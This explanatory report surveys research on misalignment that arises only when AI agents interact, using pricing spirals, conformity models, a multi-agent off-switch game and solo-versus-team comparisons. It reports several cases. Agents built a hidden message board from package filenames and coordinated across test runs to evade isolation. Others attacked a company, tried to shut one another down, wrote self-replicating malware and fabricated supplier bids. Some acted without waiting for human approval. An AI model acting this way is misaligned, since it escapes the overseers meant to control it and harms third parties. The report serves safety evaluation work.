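# Detecting misalignment that appears only when AI systems interact

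## What counts as a failure that only interaction produces

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, and each used a program that set its price based on the other's. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), although both programs were working as designed.

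This is an interaction-only failure, meaning a harmful group outcome that does not occur when the same agents do the same work separately. Each bookseller's program was one line of arithmetic, but AI agents can fail the same way, and companies increasingly run them in groups while developers mostly test them one at a time. An agent here is an AI model together with its instructions, memory and tools, acting over many steps. A population is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. They need not share a goal or an owner (the booksellers were rivals).

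A tester has to judge harm by an aggregate outcome, meaning one measured on the whole population, such as a price level, the stock of fish left in a lake, or the share of applicants whom every employer refuses. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good or bad behaviour by the components does not always produce a matching result for the system. So the tester has to choose the aggregate outcome, and the level at which it counts as harm, before looking at any agent.

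### The test: apart, then together

The definition implies a procedure. Take the same agents and the same work, run them apart, run them together, and compare the aggregate outcome.

The bookseller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. The Register (2011) reported these figures from the account of Michael Eisen, the biologist who worked out the rules. Each rule had a sensible motive. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than bordeebook. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy of the book and needed a margin to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

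Against a competitor who charges a steady $40, Profnath's program sets a price of $39.93 and Bordeebook's sets $50.82, and both prices stay there. Nothing is wrong with either program. When they run against each other, each full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and there was roughly one round a day. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that when his lab first looked, used copies started at $35.54 and new ones at $1,730,045.91. Eleven more rounds are enough to reach the peak. In general, the price grows exponentially if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1, so the outcome can't be determined from either program alone.

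An agent tested apart from the others still needs something to respond to, and this input must be what the other agents would do without the interaction under test. A log of what they actually did won't work, because it already contains the effect of the interaction. For example, if bordeebook's program is given profnath's recorded prices from that April, it will still charge millions, even though nobody is now responding to it. The test should use an ordinary price instead.

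A second complication is that language models vary from run to run, so the comparison is between rates of failure. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. When the two drove together, the cars failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without this training. This is a good illustration but an incomplete test. The comparison changed the models and kept the interaction, whereas the definition calls for testing each trained model with copies of itself. Those copies would presumably clear a path, since a convention works when everybody follows it, but the experiment did not include that test.

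In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to Claude Opus 4.1 working alone and to teams of agents running on the same model. On average, the teams scored higher on the business goal but lower on adherence to the developer's published rules of behaviour. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of three settings, and GPT models showed no general gap. Some failures therefore do arise only from interaction, but a finding about one model in one arrangement can't be assumed to hold for others.

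The literature uses a stricter-sounding word, "emergent", for nearly the same thing. Darius and colleagues call a system's behaviour emergent when nobody could deduce or explain it from the behaviour of the single components. The $23 million textbook does not qualify under that definition, since two multipliers explain it completely. The working definition here requires only that the harm occur in one arm and not in the other. Harms that meet it may still be predictable, which is a reason for hope.

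### Three failures that look the same from outside

Somebody who sees only the bad aggregate outcome cannot tell which of three quite different things has happened.

The first possibility is that a group fails because of one bad agent. Suppose ten coding agents share a codebase, and the group ships broken software because one of them deletes any test that fails. Interaction didn't produce this habit, since the agent also deletes failing tests when it works alone, and an ordinary evaluation of that agent could have caught it.

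Failures can also be correlated, meaning that many agents fail at once because they share a model or a component, even if they never interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse". Suppose forty employers screen applicants with agents that all run on one model, and the model misreads CVs with an unusual date format. An applicant who uses that format is rejected by all forty. This is not an interaction-only failure, because the agents exchanged nothing and running them one at a time produces the same forty rejections. Testing the model by itself may still miss the problem, because an error rate doesn't show whether different employers' agents make errors about the same person.

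Failures can also come from feedback, when one agent's action changes the situation that the others respond to, and their responses change the situation for the first. The booksellers' failure came from feedback alone. The best-known case where feedback combined with other causes is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another's trades. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. They also note that traders with similar strategies, reading similar signals, can all sell at the same moment, which is a correlated failure that adds to the feedback.

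Most real incidents will be mixtures of this kind. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes two ways many agents can start misbehaving together: bad ideas pass from agent to agent, or a feature of a shared environment, such as a codebase they all read, triggers the behavior in each agent independently. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents under test attacked another company, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson suspects that the agents who found the shared message board were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, part of the failure existed before the agents interacted.

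Investigators can separate the causes by removing them one at a time. They can replace the suspect agent with a clean copy, give the agents different underlying models, or cut the channel through which the agents affect one another. If the failure stops, the cause they removed was necessary, though others may be necessary too. Hammond and colleagues describe a result from Gu and colleagues (2024) in which a single doctored image, shown to one agent in a simulated network of up to a million, can spread harmful instructions to all of them through routine exchanges. Either removing the image or cutting the exchanges prevents this. Arguing about which is the "real" cause is pointless, but the two removals point to different repairs, and people usually want to know how to repair the failure.

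### What a test of one model measures

A behavioural evaluation puts one agent in a situation chosen by the tester and counts how often the agent does something harmful. AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2025, gives an agent tools and a harmful request. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 48–55% of the tasks without any attempt to trick it. This result estimates the conditional probability of a harmful action, given situations like those in the test set.

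Other agents enter that estimate only if the tester writes them into the situation, and then usually as a script. A script does not respond, so the loop stays open. (Even within its own territory the method gives no single verdict. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. It came to 0.10.)

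Li and colleagues also write that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict the dynamics of a group, which seems too strong. Anybody who measured the two booksellers separately, at several competitor prices, would have found both multipliers and could have forecast the price spiral to the dollar. Single-agent evaluations usually check whether an agent's action is acceptable in a given situation. That check would miss the problem here, because a price 27% above a competitor's is acceptable. It is more useful to measure how the agent's action changes as the others' actions change, but few evaluations are set up to do that.

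Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes an input, and look for patterns that correspond to a concept, a goal or a plan, such as an intention to deceive. This can reveal things that the model's behaviour doesn't. But the method still measures only one model's processing of one input, and other agents appear only as text in that input.

When a harm requires no bad intention in any agent, even perfect interpretability would reveal nothing incriminating in any of them. Anyone can read all of profnath's program, for example, and it is just a multiplication by 0.9983, with no sign of greed or of a $23 million price. Reading agents' internals might well catch deliberate collusion, and Hammond and colleagues recommend research on this. They also warn that techniques for finding one agent's goals may not carry over easily to goals that exist only at the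 level of the group.

Developers have been slow to publish multi-agent evaluations. Writing in late August 2026, Anderson found only two in the system cards released with new models: some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run businesses.

### A map of what to look for

The usual classification, from Hammond and colleagues, first sorts failures by the agents' goals and the behaviour their designers intended. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, like the cars with clashing conventions. In conflict, they have different goals and reach an outcome that could be improved for some of them without making the others worse off. Overfishing is the standard example. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing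 software, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, which has been read as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

Beneath these lie seven risk factors, the mechanisms that can bring any of the failures about:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something relevant that another does not, as with the seller and the buyer of a used car, and deals fail or deception pays.
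- Network effects: the outcome depends on who is connected to whom. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again, the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
- Selection pressures: training, and later the choices of users and developers, can favour agents with undesirable dispositions, for example because those agents win.
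- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another produce runaway loops, endless cycles or chaos.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise lose good deals, and agents that can bind themselves can also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: the group has capabilities or goals that no member has. The authors knew of no example among advanced AI agents when they wrote.
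- Multi-agent security: combinations of agents open new lines of attack. In one experiment a well-guarded model and a weaker unguarded one, used together, produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, where each alone managed less than 3%.

This is a list of mechanisms, and a mechanism can be at work without producing an interaction-only failure. For instance, correlated failure through shared models is listed under network effects, but it shows up just as well when the agents run separately. The news articles are a borderline case. Each rewrite loses four or five points on average, which would probably pass a test of one rewrite, but the losses from eight rewrites add up to harm. Whether this counts as an interaction-only failure depends on the tester's threshold for harm, which is a good reason to set the threshold before testing.

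It also helps not to treat "multi-agent risk" as a separate kind of risk. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, called multi-agent systems a catalyst of other risks more than a risk of their own. That fits the cases above, where familiar harms (overcharging, a blocked ambulance, a break-in) came about in a new way.

### Ways of looking

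Investigators have eight main methods.

- Population models: measure each agent's response function, the probability that it takes an action given what the rest of the group is doing, and calculate where a whole group would end up.
- Group-versus-solo comparisons: give the same tasks to one model alone and to a team that runs on it.
- Agent-based models: simulate many simple programmed agents that follow stated rules, and observe the group outcome.
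- Sandboxes: let real language-model agents interact in a closed environment and record everything.
- Model swaps: replace one model by another in some or all agents of a running system and measure the effect.
- Ecosystem audits: examine many deployed systems together, including what they share and whom they fail jointly.
- Monitoring of aggregate outcomes: watch the price level or the share of refusals while the system runs.
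- Reconstruction: work back from the records of an incident to its cause.

We need to ask what each of them can reveal and where its validity ends. Reid and colleagues centre their guidance on validity, by which they mean whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results and matches what happens in the world. The two multipliers are enough to reveal the booksellers' whole price spiral, and extending them to the end of May 2011 gives a price of about $650 billion. But they hold only while both owners leave their programs alone, which stopped being the case after profnath noticed the spiral on 18 April.

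## Predicting a group's behaviour from tests on single agents

Each bookseller's multiplier is a simple response function because it gives exactly one price for any price the rival charges. A language model's response function gives a probability for each possible answer. A tester can't read these probabilities directly off the model, but can estimate them by describing many hypothetical states of the group to a single agent and counting how often it gives each answer.

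### What developers test now

The multi-agent tests that developers publish mostly measure capabilities rather than alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has three, all in the chapter on capabilities. Two are team versions of BrowseComp, in which agents search the web for obscure facts, and ProgramBench. The third tests harnesses, the software that coordinates a team. The chapter on alignment has no section on multi-agent tests, and Anthropic's process for assessing the gravest risks starts from "capability evaluations of individual models".

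Such tests can still reveal something relevant to safety. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a team scored 86.57% on BrowseComp and a single agent 83.73%. A later check found 11 problems that the team had solved by an unintended route and three that the single agent had. Anthropic handled the two sets differently, so the counts don't show that teams cheat more. In the more recent card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

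Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a test of interaction. In the solo version, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In the Arena, several models compete at one location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the 24 July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists fabricated supplier bids, broken truces and ignored refunds among Opus 5's methods.

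The difference between $7,000 and $11,182 does not isolate the effect of interaction, because the Arena also adds competitors for the same customers. One round shows how Opus 5 behaved against two particular rivals, but is weak evidence of how it would behave against others. Any measured response also applies only to the model version tested, because conduct depends on training. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced similar lying and cartel-forming to business-specific training and to training that makes Claude resist adversarial agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

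### Measuring how one agent responds to a group

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, estimated response functions for nine language models and tested whether those functions predicted how groups behaved. Each group had 50 agents running on the same model, and each agent held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the opinions of the other 49, listed under random names in random order, and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and didn't see its previous answer. The researchers used 100 opinion pairs, mostly political, with a few trivial ones such as cats and dogs.

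A single number describes the state of such a group:

m = (N_a − N_b)/N

Here N_a and N_b are the numbers of agents supporting opinions A and B, and N is the size of the group. So m is 1 when every agent supports A, −1 when every agent supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly split.

The list is all an agent receives from the others, so an invented list with ten supporters of A and 39 of B is the same input as a real one. The test therefore needs only one agent. Most deployed systems do not limit what agents receive from each other in this way.

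For almost every model and opinion pair, the probability of choosing A followed one S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity, or how steeply the agent's answer follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses A or B with equal probability regardless of the others' opinions, and at a high β it nearly always sides with the majority. The parameter h measures bias. The agent is undecided when m = −h, so an agent with h = 0.2 favours A until 60% of the group supports B.

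### When a group gets stuck

Agents who answer when the group is at m have an average opinion of 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). If this average is above m, the group drifts towards A, and if it is below m, the group drifts towards B. The group stops drifting where the two are equal:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

De Marzo and colleagues borrowed this self-consistent equation from the physics of magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours while an outside field pulls it in one direction.

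If β = 2 and h = 0.2, three values of m solve the equation. At m ≈ 0.98, nearly all the agents support A, the option they prefer. At m ≈ −0.87, about 94% support B, and the group stays there. The third solution, m ≈ −0.43, is the threshold between these two outcomes. The group tends to move towards A if fewer than about 36 of the 50 agents start out supporting B, and towards B if more do.

The state at −0.87 is metastable, which means that it lasts for a long time although the agents' own preferences point elsewhere. (In a finite group, chance eventually ends it, after a wait that depends on the group's size.)

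With h = 0.3 and the same β, the two lower solutions disappear. Even a group that starts out unanimous for B now works its way back to A. The switch happens at the bias where the curve tanh(β(m + h)) only just touches the line m, which requires the curve to equal m and to have a slope of 1 at the same point. The slope there is β(1 − m²), so m² = 1 − 1/β, and substituting this into the self-consistent equation gives the boundary:

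h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

(artanh is the inverse of tanh.) At β = 2, h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A population can stay trapped against its own preference if, and only if, its bias is smaller than h_c. If β is 1 or less, it can't be trapped at any bias, because the agents damp a majority instead of amplifying it. The product of the booksellers' multipliers had a similar threshold at 1.

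An ordinary evaluation would have trouble seeing any of this. At an even split, agents with h = 0.2 pick the preferred option 69% of the time and agents with h = 0.3 pick it 77% of the time. Both look like agents with a moderate preference for A. Worse, the 77% doesn't settle the matter even if the tester measures it perfectly, because a more conformist agent with a weaker bias gets the same score:

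| Conformity β | Bias h | Picks preferred option at an even split | Boundary h_c | Can the group stay trapped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.27 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 77% | 0.27 | No |
| 3 | 0.2 | 77% | 0.43 | Yes |

A tester therefore has to sample the whole curve, including points where a near-unanimous majority opposes the agent's preference. Testing 21 values of m with 100 queries each takes 2,100 short queries to one model, which requires little compute.

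Mixed populations need a curve for each model. Suppose half the agents have h = 0.2 and half have h = 0.3, all with β = 2. Averaging the two curves gives a metastable state in which about 90% of the group supports B. Agents with h = 0.3 could never get stuck in a group of their own kind, but they do get stuck in this mixed group, so a model that passes the test in a uniform group may still fail in a mixed one.

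### How well the prediction held

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the trapped region with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The smaller models in the study, such as Llama 3.1 8B, conformed less and had fewer trapped pairs.

These percentages depend heavily on the list of opinions, which the researchers put together by hand. The list includes the right to die twice, in nearly the same words, and gun rights several times. The models were also small or fast, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum wherever a model had such a setting. The figures may therefore not hold for a current frontier model that reasons before it answers.

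The test of the boundary is better evidence, because it could easily have failed. De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. The boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups recovered.

Whether an initial majority can trap a group in the option it doesn't prefer depends on both the model and the topic. With the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups of Gemma agents that started from an even split always settled on the first. When 70% started out supporting the second, some runs ended on each option, and at 90% nearly all ended on the second. But Gemma groups always recovered their preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels, and Llama 3.1 8B groups always recovered their preference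 on the gender pair.

The researchers also pushed groups from outside by adding agents that never changed their stated opinion, then later removing them. For pairs in the trapped region, a large enough push moved the whole group to the other opinion, and it stayed there after the added agents had gone. The agents had no memory, so their current opinions alone kept the group there. For pairs outside the region, the group went back to its earlier opinion. The size of the push needed roughly matched a prediction from β and h. An investigator may therefore be unable to explain a group's state by examining its current members, because the agents that caused it may have left.

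### Whether this is misalignment

De Marzo and colleagues define collective misalignment as a departure from what a group does spontaneously when it starts from an even split. For example, a group of agents that prefer pizza but have settled on pasta counts as misaligned. The definition doesn't involve human values, so a group that spontaneously agreed on something terrible would count as aligned, and an outside push that moved it to something better would count as misaligning it.

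The experiments show that a group's position can depend more on its history than on its members' preferences. This becomes a finding about safety only once someone has specified which option is harmful. Suppose 50 agents vote on whether a software change is safe to release, and each tends to vote no when it sees an even split. The tester should then check whether a majority for yes would last if one formed.

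The claim that each agent is "perfectly aligned when tested alone" also needs qualification. De Marzo and colleagues measured bias with the list of other agents in view, and an agent's answer could differ with no list at all. The S-shape appeared with all five prompt wordings they tried, but β and h shifted enough that the same pair could be inside the trapped region with one wording and outside it with another. Predicting a particular deployment therefore requires testing with its actual prompt.

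### Agents that give reasons

In these experiments, every agent saw the opinions of all the others, but not the reasons for them. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) changed both conditions. It simulated more than 10,000 groups. In most of them, 32 agents with different backgrounds discussed a question for eight rounds, and each agent heard only from its own connections, some of which it regarded as friendly and some as unfriendly. Each message gave a position and one reason for it. The questions were either competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements to agree or disagree with.

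El and colleagues predicted each agent's next answer from three inputs: the positions of its friendly connections, those of its unfriendly connections, and a personal leaning estimated from its background and the question. They fed these into the same S-shaped curve that De Marzo and colleagues used. They scored the predictions with a balanced measure, on which always predicting that agents will keep their current answer earns 50 out of 100. On questions left out of the fitting, the rule scored 75 to 86 for the next round across four models.

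Forecasting all eight rounds from the starting positions alone is harder. The rule scored 61 to 77 on this task, a modest improvement over the 53 to 65 obtained by assuming that no agent ever changes position. On mathematics questions with two of the models, the rule was less than two points better than a cruder one in which every agent responds to the average of the whole group.

The method also worked on a larger mixed group of 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule scored 81.9 on political statements and 80.0 on mathematics when predicting the next round, and 70.4 and 67.4 when predicting the whole discussion. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than any model in the opinion experiments, but its agents were about as predictable.

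Some of the remaining prediction error is due to chance. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and connections, and the runs often ended differently, so a forecast for a single group can only be a probability. Over many groups, the predicted shares of different outcomes, such as a lasting split or a reversed majority, were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

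El and colleagues fitted their response rule to recordings of groups. They showed that a simple rule describes a discussion fairly well, but not that single-agent tests could have found the rule beforehand. Such tests would probably have worked in their setup, since an agent sees only its background, the question and the latest messages, all of which a tester can write. But the invented messages would have to be realistic. On mathematics questions, friendly connections who held the correct answer had more influence than those who held the wrong one, presumably because they gave better reasons, which a count of positions doesn't capture.

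### Asking what an agent does when the others don't wait

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. In their model, each agent can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. An agent counts as individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, it likes waiting at least as much as its other options.

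The example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

When the second agent is off, the first agent's expected payoff is 0.49 if it waits and 0.48 if it acts, so it waits. When the second agent acts without asking, the first agent's expected payoff is −0.18 if it waits and −0.10 if it acts, so it acts too. Waiting would then let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent believes is bad. The second agent reasons the same way. Both acting is the only outcome in which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice.

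The result doesn't require agents that are barely corrigible to begin with, even though the margin in this example is only 0.01. Under the paper's conditions, an agent with this much uncertainty waits when it is alone as long as its expected profit is no more than 0.5. With the same mirrored beliefs, both agents prefer to act once the other acts if their expected profit is above 0.3. So any expected profit between 0.3 and 0.5 produces two agents that pass when tested alone but fail when they interact.

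Individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in a group of any size if the value of their actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. Even a small departure from this sum can change that. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits, but if acting alongside another agent brings a bonus of 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 and acts.

Single-agent tests can still be useful despite this failure. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that whether an agent waits while the other acts depends only on what its own action would add to the other's, under the same condition that applies to an agent alone. A tester can present that situation to one agent. A shutdown test that leaves out the other agents covers only the case where they are all off, and the obvious fix is to add versions in which another agent has gone ahead without permission.

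Knowing how each agent would respond to the other may still leave two possible outcomes. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. If both systems wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If one acts while the other waits, the one that acts gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what the other does, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do.

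This theory assumes two perfectly rational agents that know each other's beliefs, choose at the same time and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test any language models, so their result suggests what to test for but doesn't show how often real agents would fail such a test.

### Inputs that nobody thought to test

Every prediction so far assumes that the tester knows what the agents will see of one another. Anderson recounts that in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the agents made a hidden message board out of filenames in a compromised package manager, a system that stores software components. OpenAI cleared the board once without noticing it, and the agents later set it up again. The UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs through public code repositories. In both cases the tests were meant to keep the agents apart, so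 a tester listing the messages they could receive from one another would have listed none.

Memory also makes agents harder to test. Without it, 21 values of m cover the group's states well enough. If an agent's answer depends on the last ten states, there are 21¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 17 trillion. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to guess which parts of the history matter. El and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agents only the latest round of messages, along with a fixed set of connections and one two-sided question at a time.

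Agents with tools can do more than pick A or B, and their actions change the environment that the others work in. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents in a shared codebase with conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. A tester could learn something by writing "another agent has undone your work" into a prompt, but would have to think of each step of the escalation in advance.

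In some cases even a complete response function wouldn't help, because the tester scores each response separately and the harm comes only from their combination. The hacking group GTG-1002 split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Helping with any one of these tasks was an acceptable response.

Interpretability could strengthen the predictions where they apply. A researcher could show one agent the same question with different majorities and record which internal patterns change, to learn whether the agent treats the majority as evidence or merely copies it. The two kinds of agent might have the same response function in the test but behave differently in deployment, for example when the majority is plainly wrong. To study several agents, the researcher would have to record the internal activity of all of them during a real interaction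 and look for something that appears in one and later in another, such as a plan that no message states openly. The white-box analyses in the Opus 5 system card, which examine the model's internals, concern that single model.

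## Comparing a group of agents with the same model working alone

A paired comparison gives the same task to one agent and to a team running on the same model. It is the most direct test for an interaction-only failure, because such a failure is defined as one that appears when agents interact but not when one works alone. The comparison also works when the tester doesn't know what the agents will see of one another, whereas predictions from single-agent tests fail in that case.

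### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, the task, the documents and the tools, so that the two arms differ only in how the agents are arranged.
2. Match the effort. Nine agents read, write and retry more than one agent does, and extra effort alone can change an answer.
3. Score usefulness and harm separately. A system that does nothing harms nobody, so a harm score by itself rewards idleness.
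4. Repeat each arm many times. Even 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.
5. Calculate the gap both with and without refusals.
6. Ask people to rate a sample of the outputs without telling them which arm produced each one, and compare their ratings with the automatic grader's.

The first rule is easy to break by accident. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation made some models more harmful and Claude less harmful, but its delegating agents also faced a pressure to perform that the solo agents didn't.

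### The AI Organizations study

Shen and colleagues used 12 tasks. Ten involve writing a consulting proposal, and each of these is based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities who refinance and pay late fees. The other two tasks involve writing software. One program recommends news articles and should attract views without spreading misinformation. The other selects intensive-care patients for sepsis treatment while keeping costs down.

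In the consulting teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. In the software teams, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. The researchers allowed the solo coder more iterations because it had to do the whole job. They also gave the solo consultant a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate their deliberations, so that role-playing would be less likely to explain any difference between the team and the solo consultant. They ran each consulting scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times.

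In the bank scenario, a solo Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the vulnerable customers and proposed financial-health programmes instead. It scored 7 out of 7 on ethics and 2 out of 7 on business goals. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed using low-income zip codes to find profitable borrowers, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. The team scored 2.5 on ethics and 5.5 on business goals.

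These scores are averages over seven grader models, which used a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Over the ten consulting scenarios, solo agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. The software tasks needed no grader because the researchers could run the programs on test data and count the missed patients.

Some of this gap arises because solo agents refused more often. Their refusals averaged 6.86 on ethics, while their proposals that did what the client asked averaged 5.75. Excluding refusals reduces the gap to 2.27 points, so refusals account for about a fifth of the full gap. The smaller figure compares how harmful the work is once the system agrees to do it. It shouldn't replace the larger one, because refusing is one way a solo agent avoids harm, and the teams lost this protection through interaction. When some agents refused, the willing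 ones stopped emailing them and carried on.

Removing refusals can also leave the solo and team arms with different mixes of scenarios, so Shen and colleagues also compared the arms within scenarios. The gap remained. For example, in a scenario about growing a social media app, solo agents averaged 6.53 and teams averaged 3.41.

To check the grader against human judgment, crowdworkers rated 74 consulting proposals, all in the same format. They were asked to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave solo proposals an average of 0.72 and team proposals 0.38, while the grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. Both rated solo proposals higher, but relative to the spread of scores, the crowdworkers' gap was half as large as the grader's (0.87 standard deviations against 1.74). The rank correlation between the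 two sets of ratings was only 0.57. A grader like this is good enough to compare averages over many proposals, but I wouldn't trust it on a single one. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how much people would have disagreed with each other.

### What goes wrong inside the teams

Shen and colleagues found two mechanisms in the transcripts, the first being that ethical constraints get lost when a manager splits up the task. An agent with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, usually did it without considering whom the proposal would hurt, whereas a solo agent saw the whole request.

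In one pair of runs on the news task, an agent in the team wrote documentation that gave minimising misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. As a result, 88% of the team's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for the solo agent. The ranking looks more like a bug than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for views, and Shen and colleagues accept that capability failures can cause alignment failures.

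The second mechanism is that teams ignore objectors. When consulting agents raised ethical concerns, the others didn't respond and left them out of later emails. Reviewers in the software teams were too deferential. One approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation without mentioning that it conflicted with the balanced ranking algorithm the reviewer had built.

Reading transcripts can suggest causes but can't test them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same two software tasks with five Claude models, using teams of one manager and eight coders. For each run, a grader model recorded whether any agent tried out the finished program, whether any noticed harm, and whether any attempted a fix. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for solo agents' programs than for teams' programs.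 Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which suggests that teams did worse on this task mostly because no agent took responsibility for the whole system. The behaviours explained much less of the difference on the news task. The grader was shown each run's result before it read the transcripts, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

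Changing the teams gives better evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a safety specification for everyone and make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this combination reliably brought teams back to the solo level, while peer review and a group chat did not. The researchers also ran a second solo baseline, adding two sentences that made the solo agent responsible for safety. Without this baseline, the fix might have looked good only because its prompts mentioned safety.

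### Whether a better model closes the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated their comparison with Opus 4.5, which gives four groups of runs: solo and team, each with the old model and the new. They fitted this equation to the scores:

score = constant + β₁·team + β₂·new + β₃·(team × new)

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a solo agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. So β₁ is the effect of using a team with the old model, β₂ is the effect of upgrading a solo agent, and β₃ is the extra effect of the upgrade on a team. β₃ would be zero if the upgrade made teams and solo agents more ethical by the same amount, and it would equal −β₁ if the upgrade removed the gap between them.

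These are the resulting ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to a solo Opus 4.1 agent:

| | Consultancy | News | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 team (β₁) | −0.483 | −0.142 | −0.154 |
| Opus 4.5 solo (β₂) | +0.066 | +0.213 | +0.024 |
| Opus 4.5 team (β₁ + β₂ + β₃) | +0.021 | +0.071 | +0.017 |
| Gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) | −0.045 | −0.142 | −0.007 |

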